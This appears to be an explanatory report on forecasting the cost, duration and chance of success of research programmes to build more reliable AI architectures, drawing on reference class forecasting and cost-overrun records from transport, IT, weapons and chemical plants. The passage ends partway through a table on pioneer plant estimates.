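# Forecasting the cost and duration of building more reliable AI systems

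## What a forecast for a reliable-AI programme has to estimate

Before a large project such as a railway begins, planners usually estimate its cost and completion date, and afterwards anyone can compare the estimates with the outcome. Projects to build AI systems that fail less often than current ones call for the same kind of estimate. Most of these projects depend on research that nobody has yet done.

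Suppose a funder likes a research team's design for a reliable AI system and asks how much it will cost and how long it will take. These are the sixth and seventh of the eight questions in the *Heilmeier Catechism*, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, asks about every programme it considers. DARPA also asks about the risks and about the mid-term and final "exams" that will check for success.

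Teams starting such work often cannot say how much it will cost or how long it will take. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new Massachusetts non-profit founded to invent AI mechanisms that are safe by design. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai. On its website, they answer the question of whether this approach is fast enough with "It has to be", and add that cryptography moved quickly once the right people converged on the right questions. They give no date, which is fair for people doing foundational research but leaves a funder unable to budget.

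Reliability is how often a system does what it should, across all the conditions it will meet. An architecture is an AI system's basic design: its components, how its builders train them and how they fit together. A research programme is an organised effort, with a budget and a team, to reach a goal that may not be feasible. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to research statistics, similarly describes research as planned and budgeted but uncertain in its outcome.

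AI agents (systems that take actions by themselves, such as issuing a refund) can have the same success rate but differ in how consistently they behave when they repeat a task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs of a task that succeed. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For example, if two agents are each right 90% of the time, one that always fails on the same tenth of the tasks has a consistency of 1, while one that fails on any task one time in ten has a consistency of 0.64. An operator can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but can't do this for the second because it may fail on any task.

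### Two routes to reliability

One route is to make existing models more dependable through further training, testing and outside checks on what they do. Rabanser and colleagues provide some evidence of how fast this happens without a special effort. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of test tasks, repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions and injected faults into the tools. Accuracy rose a great deal over those two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on customer-service tasks and hardly any on open-ended ones. Two sets of tasks are a narrow evidence base. The models' stated confidence came to match their results better and they broke fewer rules, but their consistency barely changed. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers had deliberately trained for the qualities that improved. If so, the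 slow overall trend is a poor guide to what a programme aimed at reliability could achieve.

The other route is to build a new architecture, and three families of design recur in the literature:

- Proof-carrying systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose an AI with a mathematical model of the world, a written specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm.
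- Non-agentic predictors. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and answer questions with explicit probabilities instead of pursuing goals, and could vet the actions of other AI systems.
- Neurosymbolic designs. These join neural networks, which learn from examples, to software that reasons by explicit rules. As Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, the rule-based layer can check, repair or reject what the network proposes.

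Funders already back work on proof-carrying systems, in a British programme called Safeguarded AI, and on Scientist AI.

The case for paying for a new architecture rests largely on the limits of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if a driverless car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while the roads stay as they were during the test. Other drivers may learn to act more aggressively around such cars, and the estimate would then no longer hold. Proofs are also limited, because they hold only relative to the specification and the model of the world. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights and still obey its rule, because both lead to the same decision. But if the same learned concepts are reused in an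 emergency vehicle, which is allowed to cross red lights, people are in danger.

The routes overlap. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Thanapalasingam, van Harmelen and colleagues (2026) argue that many leading AI systems already combine learning with formal reasoning, including some that few people would call neurosymbolic. A team that adds a verifier to a model it can buy pays for the verifier and benefits whenever the model improves. Having to train a new kind of model adds to the cost, and the team may have to catch up with its competitors before anyone wants the result.

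### Four quantities

A complete forecast has four parts: the chance that the programme succeeds, how long it takes, what it costs, and the level of reliability at which the work counts as finished. Funders tend to ask for the duration and cost, but the reliability level has to be set first because the other three have no definite value without it.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which succeeds on 90% of its tasks, and fails unpredictably on the rest, may make a useful assistant and still be unacceptable on its own. A programme building an agent to change bookings and issue refunds for an airline could therefore set one of two targets. The first is nine correct actions in ten, with a clerk approving each action. The second is at most one wrong action in 100,000, with no clerk. The second target's permitted failure rate is 10,000 times lower.

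For the assistant, the team might buy an existing model and be done within months. A trial on 400 requests would measure a success rate near 90% to within about three percentage points. For the unattended agent, somebody would first have to find a method that works. The trial alone would then have to run to about 300,000 requests without a single error before the team could claim, with 95% confidence, to have met the standard. An estimate of "three years, £20 million, 80% likely to succeed" could be generous for the assistant and have no basis for the unattended agent. A funder who reads only "a dependable booking agent" in the proposal cannot know which system the estimate covers, and the team can decide afterwards which one it meant.

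People who build physical things call this fixing the scope. In its *Cost Estimating Guidance* (2021), the UK's Infrastructure and Projects Authority defines an estimate as a forecast of the resources a project needs "within a defined scope and schedule". It also asks for the estimate to be a range that narrows as the project matures.

P50 is the figure that the actual cost has a 50% chance of not exceeding, and P80 is the figure that it has an 80% chance of not exceeding. P80 does not mean "plus or minus 20%", a misreading that the Australian Department of Finance warns against in *Defining P50 and P80*. The department also shows why adding up the most likely cost of every item gives too low a total. In its example, earthworks will most likely cost $5 million, but could cost as little as $4 million or as much as $7 million. The average of the three figures is about $5.3 million, which is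 above the most likely cost because the highest figure is further from it than the lowest. The sum of the most likely costs also leaves out things that may go wrong, such as bad weather or a change in the owner's requirements. For the department's fictional project, that sum is at about P15, which means the actual cost has an 85% chance of exceeding it.

The same labels work for duration, but a research programme, unlike most bridge projects, may never reach its goal. If *S* is the chance that it ever does, and *F*(*t*) is the chance that it does so within *t* years if it succeeds, then the chance of a finished system within *t* years is *S* × *F*(*t*). For example, *S* might be 60%, with half of the successful cases finishing within six years and five-sixths within ten. A team that assumes success without saying so will report a P50 of six years. The funder's real P50 is ten years, since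 60% of five-sixths is 50%. There is no P80, because the chance of a finished system never rises above 60%, however long the funder waits.

Cost always has a P50 and a P80, because even an abandoned programme has a final cost. But the cost of a success includes the cost of the failed attempts before it. If each attempt costs £50 million and one in four works, a success costs £200 million on average.

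### Inside view and outside view

A team can estimate these figures in two ways. It can take the inside view and build the estimate from the details of the project, such as eighteen months to design a language for describing the world, two years for the verifier and a year for the demonstration. Or it can take the outside view and base the estimate on how similar past projects, called the reference class, turned out. For a proof-carrying AI system, the reference class might be earlier attempts to build new kinds of AI or earlier efforts to prove large pieces of software correct, and the estimate will depend on which class the team chooses.

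Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, argues that the outside view is much more likely than an equally skilled inside view to give a realistic estimate, because people who plan from the inside tend to underestimate time, cost and risk (the planning fallacy). The Australian Department of Finance has noticed something similar in its own projects. If early estimates were true P50 figures, about half of all budgets should fall as planning proceeds, but this does not happen, and the department suspects optimism. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers on the outside view and found a generally positive record, with important reservations, several of which bear directly on AI.

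### What makes these forecasts hard

Some of the steps in a research programme are unknown at the outset. The OECD accepts that nobody can determine the cost and time of a research project precisely in advance, or be sure that it will achieve its objectives "to any degree at all". US tax rules, which the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reproduces in *Definitions of Research and Development*, treat work as research only if the available information does not establish a method or the right design. Proof-carrying AI has several such gaps. The approach proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues would need formal definitions of harm and causation, and they concede that neither is easy to formalise in general. Marra and colleagues list as an open problem the question of when guarantees about the parts of a system extend to the whole. A planner can schedule a year for defining harm,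 but the year is a guess. The usual way of computing a P80 offers little help, because it simulates the risks that somebody has identified and leaves out any step that nobody has thought of.

There is also no agreed standard for when a general-purpose AI system is reliable enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Janků, Reddel and colleagues, in *We have no science of safe AI*, find no established equivalent for general-purpose AI, partly because the same model can be used for tasks as different as designing aircraft and testing drugs. They would base the required reliability on what a system is capable of, regardless of how its owner uses it. That is reasonable for regulators, but it makes forecasting harder because a more capable system would have to meet a stricter target, and the target could rise during the programme.

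Few comparable cases exist. Flyvbjerg, who strongly favours the outside view, concedes that a reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. He replies that most projects use well-known technology and are new only to the people doing them, but this does not apply to a new AI architecture. Widening the class adds cases that resemble the project less, while narrowing it leaves too few to be useful, a trade-off that Cantarelli and colleagues also report. Planners also tend to think their project is more unusual than it is, which Flyvbjerg named uniqueness bias. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) cites research in which managers who saw their projects as unique performed significantly worse than others. A new AI design may be unlike anything tried before, but people also say this about projects that have plenty of precedents.

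People who make estimates often gain from low ones. Flyvbjerg distinguishes optimism, which is self-deception, from strategic misrepresentation, in which planners knowingly understate costs to win funding. Better statistics can correct an honest optimist but will not stop someone who understates costs on purpose. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a group of critics who instead attribute overruns mostly to complexity and plain error, and who note that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. A funder of AI research has reason to consider both explanations, because the work is complex enough for large honest errors and the teams compete for grants.

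Finally, the technology changes during a programme. The models that Rabanser and colleagues tested range from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, little more than two years apart, and many research programmes last longer than that. New tools may shorten the work. RESI, for example, plans to have AI agents help write and check its proofs from the start. Such changes also weaken the outside view because, as Cantarelli and colleagues observe, developments during a project can make the original reference class a poor match. Ordinary models may also improve, so a team could meet its budget, deadline and reliability target and still deliver a system less dependable than the models on sale by then.

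## How reference class forecasting works

Reference class forecasting is the formal version of the outside view. A forecaster gathers records of similar past projects, measures how far their outcomes differed from their estimates, and corrects the new estimate by the same proportion. The method grew out of research on why people misjudge their own plans.

### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy in 1979. People who commit it are confident that their own project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky thought neglecting information about similar cases was perhaps the largest source of error in forecasting.

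Flyvbjerg retells an example from Kahneman, who belonged to a team of academics and teachers writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how many months the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall similar teams at the same stage. He said that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. He thought this team's resources and potential were slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but hardly anyone used the curriculum.

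The expert already knew all this when he wrote down his own estimate of no more than 30 months. His recollections also gave both parts of a research forecast, the chance of finishing at all (60%) and the time taken by the teams that did (seven to ten years).

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, looked for the same error in ordinary work. They asked 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses for a best guess of when they would submit, and for the dates they would expect if everything went as well or as badly as it could. The course coordinator recorded when the theses arrived. On average, the students guessed 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third met their best guess, and slightly more than half missed even their worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so the real delay was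 longer.

The students' guesses were still informative. Those who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Estimates like these are worth using if a forecaster can correct their usual error.

Reminding people of the past does not alone correct their optimistic bias. In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer exercise to complete within one or two weeks. One group simply predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to past deadlines they had usually finished. Both groups took about a day longer than they predicted. A third group also had to describe how their usual pattern could repeat itself with this exercise, and they predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. This removed the bias but did not make individual predictions more precise. The typical error was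 about two days in all three groups, because the third group's predictions were too long as often as they were too short.

### The three steps

Flyvbjerg sets out the method as follows:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, such as how far each project's final cost exceeded its estimate.
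3. Place the new project in the distribution.

In Kahneman and Tversky's terms, the method moves the planners' best guess towards the reference class average and widens their range of uncertainty towards that of the class. The forecaster does not try to predict which events will delay the project.

The calculation needs a consistent measure of cost overrun, which is actual cost divided by estimated cost, minus one, with inflation taken out. Most projects have several estimates, and later ones tend to be more accurate, so the choice of estimate affects the result. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) use the budget at the time of the decision to build, because they want to know how well informed the people who approved the project were.

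### A worked example

*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to Switzerland's planned underground store for radioactive waste. The study's client, the Swiss foundation Schweizerische Energie-Stiftung, had already called for a larger safety margin in the official estimate.

For the first step, the researchers collected the cost records of 22 waste stores, 194 nuclear power stations and 31 underground mines. In statistical tests, the overruns of the stores and the power stations did not differ significantly. The mines overran by significantly less, so the researchers left them out. That gave a class of 216 projects for cost and 200 for schedule.

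In the second step, they sorted the overruns from smallest to largest. Half of the projects overran their cost estimate by 67% or less, and four-fifths by 202% or less. If the new project is typical of the class, these percentages are the uplifts to add to its estimate. An estimate of £100 million becomes £167 million at P50 and £302 million at P80. The schedule uplifts are 40% and 104%, so a ten-year plan becomes 14 years at P50 and a little over 20 at P80. The table applies more of the uplifts from Budzier and colleagues to the same imaginary project.

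| Chance of staying within the figure | Cost uplift | £100m becomes | Schedule uplift | 10 years becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (P20) | 15% | £115m | 20% | 12.0 years |
| 50% (P50) | 67% | £167m | 40% | 14.0 years |
| 80% (P80) | 202% | £302m | 104% | 20.4 years |
| 90% (P90) | 281% | £381m | 145% | 24.5 years |
| 95% (P95) | 427% | £527m | 163% | 26.3 years |

A funder who sets both the budget and the deadline at P80 has a 60% to 80% chance of meeting both, depending on how often projects that run late also run over budget.

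In the third step, Budzier and colleagues assumed that the Swiss store was as risky as the rest of the class, so they made no further adjustment. They arrived at about 14 billion Swiss francs at P50 and 25 billion at P80, against an official estimate of 12 billion. Adding 67% to 12 billion would give 20 billion, not 14 billion, so they evidently started from a little over 8 billion. This is probably because the official estimate already included allowances for risk. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) warns planners to apply uplifts only to the base estimate, before any contingency, to avoid counting the same risks twice.

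The nuclear reference class contains only completed projects and three stores that were at least three-quarters built. It includes no abandoned projects like those of the 40% of curriculum teams that gave up, so a research team that used the same calculation would still have to allow for the chance of failure.

### Why the average misleads

Overruns in the nuclear data range from −30% to 1,900%. The distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. One project with a 1,900% overrun adds almost nine percentage points to the average of 216 projects but barely moves the median. In a small sample, the average depends heavily on whether such a project is included.

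IT projects show how far apart the median and average overrun can be. The UK government's report, which the consultancy behind the nuclear study also wrote, covers the costs of 5,303 IT projects. The median overrun is zero, and only about four in ten projects cost more than their estimate. The average overrun is 42%, even after the consultants excluded the highest and lowest 5% of cases. The typical project meets its budget, but a minority overrun so badly that they pull up the average.

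Which figure to use depends on how many projects the funder has. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend the average for a manager with a large portfolio, because savings on some projects can cover overruns on others. Someone who funds only one or a few projects has nothing to offset a bad result, and usually needs P80 or higher. Flyvbjerg and colleagues advise against describing the range with a standard deviation, because that suggests large savings are as likely as large overruns.

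### Optimism and strategic understatement

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that costs exceeded estimates in 86% of large transport projects and were 28% above estimates on average across the whole sample. Forecasts had not become more accurate over 70 years. If estimators were just making mistakes, their estimates should be too high about as often as too low, and should improve as data and methods do. The researchers therefore blamed the overruns on optimism or deliberate understatement.

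The test can mislead, because honest errors can look one-sided after a funder has chosen among proposals. Suppose ten teams would each need £100 million, and their honest estimates scatter evenly between £70 million and £130 million. A funder who picks the lowest estimate will almost always pick one that is too low, even though the ten are right on average. Funders choosing between research bids should expect some overrun for this reason alone.

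Optimism and deliberate understatement both produce low estimates, so the size of an overrun does not show which caused it. If optimism is a cause, estimates should be low even where nobody gains from a low figure, as they were among the thesis students. If understatement is a cause, it should be worst where projects compete for money, and the estimators should privately expect higher costs than they publish. Flyvbjerg therefore treats the two explanations as complementary, with optimism mattering most where political pressure is low and understatement where it is high.

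The evidence for understatement comes mainly from interviews. Forecasters told the American planning scholar Martin Wachs that they had revised their figures again and again until their superiors were satisfied. One had repeatedly lowered the estimated costs and raised the predicted passenger numbers for a local politician who was competing for a federal grant. When the project missed both forecasts, the politician blamed the staff. In later interviews for Flyvbjerg and colleagues, another planner said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", and explained that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. These interviews show that planners understate costs on purpose, but not how much of the total overrun this accounts for.

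Incentives affect honest forecasts too. According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, paying people for accurate predictions reduces the planning fallacy, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. A funder who rewards only speed may therefore get more optimistic forecasts, even from honest people.

Flyvbjerg argues that reference class forecasting bypasses both problems because it uses past outcomes directly. But the uplift still multiplies an estimate that somebody has to supply. Cantarelli and colleagues report concerns that sponsors who expect an uplift will lower their first estimate to offset it. A team that wants a budget of £100 million and expects a 67% uplift can submit an estimate of £60 million. The uplifts in the nuclear study would not correct this unless the estimators in the class had lowered their estimates in the same way. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend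 that an independent unit check the assumptions and apply the uplift.

### How accurate the method has been

Most comparisons favour the method, though nearly all come from construction. Cantarelli and colleagues and the UK government's report both describe a study by Bayram and Al-Jibouri, who had records of 420 public buildings in Turkey. They calculated uplifts from three-quarters of the records and tested them on the rest, and the corrected estimates were closer to the final costs. The advantage was greatest before the design was complete, and simple regression did better once detailed estimates existed. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four reference classes, from a whole sector to projects by the same company. The class most similar to the project being forecast gave the best forecasts, and the method beat other methods only when the similarity was high enough.

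Chang and colleagues trained some forecasters of political events in probabilistic reasoning, and the trained forecasters were more accurate than the others. Comparison classes and base rates contributed most to the improvement. This result supports the outside view as a way of thinking, but provides little evidence about cost uplifts for research. When Prater, Kirytopoulos and Ma reviewed the literature in 2017, they found no experimental, statistically validated research on the method's effectiveness except on engineering projects.

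Other results are less favourable. Fridgeirsson examined 110 transport projects in Iceland and saw no urgent need for the method, because the road administration's own estimates already worked well. Lordan-Perret and colleagues studied the decommissioning of nine American nuclear plants and found that traditional estimates could do better at moderate levels of certainty, while reference class forecasts tended to do better at high levels. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan applied the method to 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank had financed. The method screened out some projects that lost money, but also some that were worth building, and the portfolio as a whole did no better. A research funder who adds a large uplift to the estimates in every proposal also risks rejecting good proposals.

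*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) follows a Danish railway programme from the inside. In January 2009 parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner to replace all the country's railway signals, on a budget that the railway agency had prepared with reference class forecasting. After several years of apparently smooth progress, the agency announced that it would spend the entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and scale back the project. Themsen concludes that no technique can remove bias from an estimate, because estimates always come from many people and organisations with their own interests. The programme also shows why a cost forecast needs a fixed scope, since a team that runs short of money can take longer or deliver less.

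Critics also cite the Edinburgh tram, which cost more than its reference class forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the forecast was a P80, which one project in five should exceed, and that the planners later went back to conventional estimates. This is a fair answer for one project, but it would excuse any single overrun. A proper test would take many P80 forecasts and check whether about four in five projects stayed within their forecasts. Cantarelli and colleagues say more research is needed on whether projects finish within their uplifted budgets.

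### The critics and Flyvbjerg's reply

The Edinburgh example comes from a broader attack by Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who called Flyvbjerg's findings "myths" and "fake news". They argue that measuring overruns from the budget at the decision to build exaggerates them, and would measure from the contract price instead. They attribute overruns to scope changes and complexity. They also call it a gross oversimplification to cover every uncertainty with one lump sum, when an estimate becomes more reliable as more information comes in.

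Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that the contract price is the right starting point for judging contractors, and the earlier budget is the right one for judging the decision to go ahead. They accept that scope changes and complexity raise costs, but they see bias as the root cause, because planners know that these things happen and still underestimate them in project after project. They also question the value of detail, citing statistical work showing that when two models fit the data equally well, the simpler one usually predicts better. They compare a planner who trusts in detail to a gambler who hopes to beat a casino by studying how the games work.

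The reply has stronger evidence that projects tend to overrun than that bias is the cause. Love's own study of 58 Australian transport projects found overruns in 95% of them, even when measured from the contract price. But honest mistakes on complex work could also produce one-sided errors, since a task that a planner forgets always adds to the cost. An uplift corrects for these errors whether or not anybody was biased, so a funder can use the method without settling the dispute.

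Chantal Cantarelli, who co-wrote the 2018 reply, led the more cautious review of 61 papers seven years later. The review found mixed evidence for optimism bias, although most studies considered it plausible. It also reports a dispute over whether an uplift covers risks that nobody has identified. Budzier and colleagues say it does, because past overruns include the effects of such risks. Critics reply that nobody can put a probability on the truly unknown. Both have a point, because the uplift covers surprises only of the kind and frequency that the past projects met.

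The review's most practical concern is the size of the uplifts, since few funders will triple a budget on the basis of a statistical table. If they add only 20% or 30%, that may be too little to cover a serious overrun but enough to encourage additions to the project. Flyvbjerg and Gardner suggest finding the likely causes of the worst overruns and preventing them. Cantarelli and colleagues call this reasonable advice, but note that nobody knows how much a given precaution should lower the uplift.

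### The reference class problem

Every project belongs to many classes, and the choice of class can change the forecast a lot. The Swiss waste store is both a nuclear facility and a deep excavation. Among the projects that Budzier and colleagues collected, the median cost overrun was 0% for mines deeper than 300 metres, 33% for shallower ones, 40% for stores of high-level waste and 68% for new nuclear power stations. A £100 million estimate therefore has a P50 of £100 million, £133 million, £140 million or £168 million, depending on which class the forecaster chooses.

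They chose the class using significance tests, which are weak evidence here because a test on samples this small can easily miss a real difference. All the nuclear projects together differed clearly from all the mines. But the 11 high-level waste stores did not differ significantly from the 11 shallower mines either, so the same kind of test would also have allowed grouping the stores with those mines. The class they chose is 90% power stations, which is why its median of 67% is almost the same as the median for power stations alone.

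Software has the same problem. In the UK government's report, the median schedule overrun is 0% for 1,318 IT projects from around the world and 51% for the 36 British ones. A British project planned to take three years should therefore take three years based on the global class and about four and a half based on the British class. Both classes meet the report's minimum size of 20 projects.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer propose giving more weight to the most similar cases and choosing the class from a large pool by stated criteria, so that nobody can pick only the favourable examples. Forecasters can also combine several classes. No fusion power station has been completed, so Brown, Lux and Cowan use other kinds of project that were comparably novel and complex. A new AI architecture calls for a similar approach, because its difficulty probably depends more on how much is unknown than on its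 being software.

### Uniqueness bias

The opposite error is uniqueness bias. Planners who believe that nothing resembles their project see no reason to look at the record at all.

The experiments by Buehler and colleagues suggest how the belief survives experience. Students who finished the computer exercise later than they had predicted rated their reasons as more temporary, and more specific to that kind of task, than students who finished on time did. Someone who blames the last delay on a broken printer sees no need to allow for it next time, and doesn't notice that accidents of some kind happen on most projects. In a further experiment, observers who predicted when someone else would finish made more use of that person's past record than people predicting for themselves, although the observers overestimated the time.

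The project researcher Graham Winch, whom Cantarelli and colleagues quote, argues that very large projects are relatively unique and that their promoters sometimes make them more unique than necessary. A team that designs its own tools where standard ones would do takes on extra risk and loses the benefit of other people's records.

Forecasts based on the past can also be too gloomy. The students with the computer exercise had typically finished earlier assignments about a day before the deadline, and if they had assumed the same again, their predictions would have been far too pessimistic. Budzier and colleagues allow a forecaster to depart from the reference class only on hard evidence, so a team that expects to do better than the class should be able to name the feature that makes its project different and point to past projects with that feature that overran by less.

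## Cost and schedule records of large and first-of-a-kind engineering projects

Projects that use familiar technology and repeat the same work tend to have small overruns. Researchers have measured this in transport, energy, IT, weapons and chemical plants. A new AI architecture doesn't fit exactly into any of these groups, but their records show how inaccurate estimates are when the technology is new.

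### From solar farms to nuclear waste stores

*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) compares the cost overruns of 258 transport projects. The average overrun was 20% for 167 roads, 34% for 33 bridges and tunnels, and 45% for 58 railways. Individual projects varied widely, with a standard deviation for bridges and tunnels of 62 percentage points, almost twice their average overrun. On 25 railways with traffic records, passenger numbers averaged 51% below the forecast.

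Flyvbjerg later extended the collection to more than 16,000 projects of over 20 types, which he and the journalist Dan Gardner describe in their 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 91.5% of the projects went over budget, over schedule or both, and the average cost overrun was 62%. The blog post *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns* lists average cost overruns for the best and worst types: 1% for solar power, 13% for wind power, 120% for nuclear power, 157% for Olympic Games and 238% for nuclear waste storage. Nuclear power stations took 65% longer than planned, according to a passage from the book in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail*.

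Some of these averages come from very few projects. In the Swiss study, the median for high-level waste stores is 40% and the average is 238%, which suggests that a few disastrous projects raised the average a lot.

Actual cost and schedule performance may be worse than the published record. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that organisations that keep good cost records probably manage their projects better than others, and that managers of badly run projects have reason to withhold their figures. Where several estimates exist, a manager can also supply the one that makes the project look best. These are plausible reasons to expect a bias, but nobody can measure its size without figures from the missing projects.

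### The power law in IT projects

IT projects are the closest of these groups to AI, because an AI system is software. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, of which 4,677 had both an estimated and an actual cost. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the average overrun was 80%. That is larger than the 42% in the UK government's report, which left out the most extreme cases.

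The difference between median and average comes from a power law, a distribution in which large values become rarer at a steady rate. Each time the size doubles, the number of projects that reach it falls by the same proportion. In this sample the pattern starts with projects that cost at least twice their estimate, as about one in ten did. If *x* is the actual cost divided by the estimate, the chance that one of these projects reaches *x* or more is

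(*x* / 2)^−1.3

About 41% of the projects that double in cost therefore go on to cost at least four times the estimate, and 12% cost at least ten times. The median cost of the projects that double is 3.4 times the estimate, but the mean is 8.7 times. Many managers assume a normal distribution, under which a project would almost never cost ten times its estimate.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the main alternative, a lognormal distribution, which also has a long tail, fitted the data significantly worse. The sample has two weaknesses. Only 29 of the 367 companies they approached supplied data, although US government agencies supplied about half of the projects under freedom of information law. Every project also counts equally, whatever its size. The worst overrun was on a small job to customise office software, budgeted at $1,500, that cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. An overrun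 of that proportion is not a realistic risk for a funder with a £50 million programme.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) compares 23 kinds of project and finds that only IT has a tail so fat that the average overrun is infinite. The average of a sample therefore never stabilizes as projects are added, because eventually one has an overrun large enough to raise it. The 2022 fit implies a finite average, though the result changed when Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted only the most extreme cases. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* gives the figures behind the 2025 study. Of 5,360 IT projects, 18% went more than 50% over budget, and the average overrun in that group was 453%.

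Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that software has such a tail because its parts depend on one another. A fault in one component forces changes in those connected to it, which can force further changes elsewhere. They showed in a computer simulation that such chain reactions can produce very large overruns. The simulation does not establish that chain reactions caused the overruns in the real projects.

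Longer projects are also riskier. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) found that the typical public-sector IT project met its budget but took 24% longer than expected. They also found that each additional year of duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk. For transport projects, Flyvbjerg reports a similar figure of 4.6 points per year of delay.

### Why repeated work overruns least

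The builder of a solar farm repeats a small task thousands of times. After installing the first few hundred panels, the builder knows what each one costs and can correct mistakes before installing the rest. A fault in one panel has little effect on the others, and the builder can sell electricity from a half-finished farm. A nuclear power station produces no electricity until almost all of it works, and its builders may never build the same design again.

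Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* describes a comparison of power projects in which the smaller ones had smaller and less frequent overruns. Hydroelectric dams averaged 1,865 megawatts and nuclear stations 987, while wind and solar farms averaged under 40. Power lines, which consist largely of repeated parts, also did well. But solar farms are small, repetitive and technically familiar, so the comparison cannot show how much each of these traits helps. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* attributes many extreme overruns in IT to custom-built work and recommends modular design as a remedy.

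Some work in an AI programme is repetitive, such as running tests or proving that each piece of software meets its specification. A team can estimate this work after doing a small part of it, but the method of proof is invented only once, so there is no early batch to base an estimate on.

### New weapons in the 1950s

RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, measured the effect of new technology in the 1950s. Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, a study first issued in 1959, compared the earliest and latest estimates of production cost for 22 aircraft and missiles. Two analysts separately corrected the figures for inflation and for changes in the number ordered. By one set of corrections, costs grew to an average of 3.2 times the earliest estimate, and by the other to 2.4 times. (Marshall and Meckling describe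 these as increases of 240% to 300%, but a cost that grows to 2.4 times the estimate has increased by 140%.)

They also asked technical experts how large an advance each weapon had attempted.

| Technical advance | Weapons | Average growth, first analyst | Average growth, second analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 times | 3.4 times |

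The final costs of the ten ambitious weapons ranged from no more than the estimate to 14.7 times the estimate. For three of those with the least growth, the only estimate on record came from late in development, when the engineers already knew much more. The classification may be flawed because the experts made it afterwards. An expert who knows that a missile ran into trouble may remember it as more ambitious than it seemed at the time.

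Marshall and Meckling believed that estimators were fairly good at costing a fixed design. Most of the error arose because the design changed. For example, one guidance system was meant to weigh a few hundred pounds and ended up weighing a ton. Estimators often defended themselves by saying they had costed a different weapon. Marshall and Meckling rejected this excuse because the people who approved a weapon wanted to know what it would cost to get a certain performance by a certain date, whatever the design.

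Ten of the weapons had usable schedule records. On average, they entered service two years late and took 1.5 times as long as planned. The worst took 2.5 times as long. Performance came closer to the plan, since the military penalised contractors more for poor performance than for delay or extra cost. Speed and range usually came close to their targets, but reliability was worse than expected more often than not.

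The contracts encouraged low estimates because the government paid whatever the work cost and rarely penalised contractors for underestimating. *Acquisition Cost Experience and Predictability* (Harman, 1971) compared weapons of the 1950s with those of the 1960s and found essentially no change in the acquisition process, though cost growth was somewhat lower in the 1960s.

### Pioneer chemical plants

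Twenty years later, RAND produced a more detailed study, *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981). It used confidential records from 34 private companies on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants. Most of the plants used some technology that was new to commercial use. The records included 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants, made at different stages of planning.

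| Estimate | Accuracy that planners expected | Average estimate as a share of final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0, during research and development | ±40% | 49% |
| Class 1, the next estimate | ±30% | 62% |
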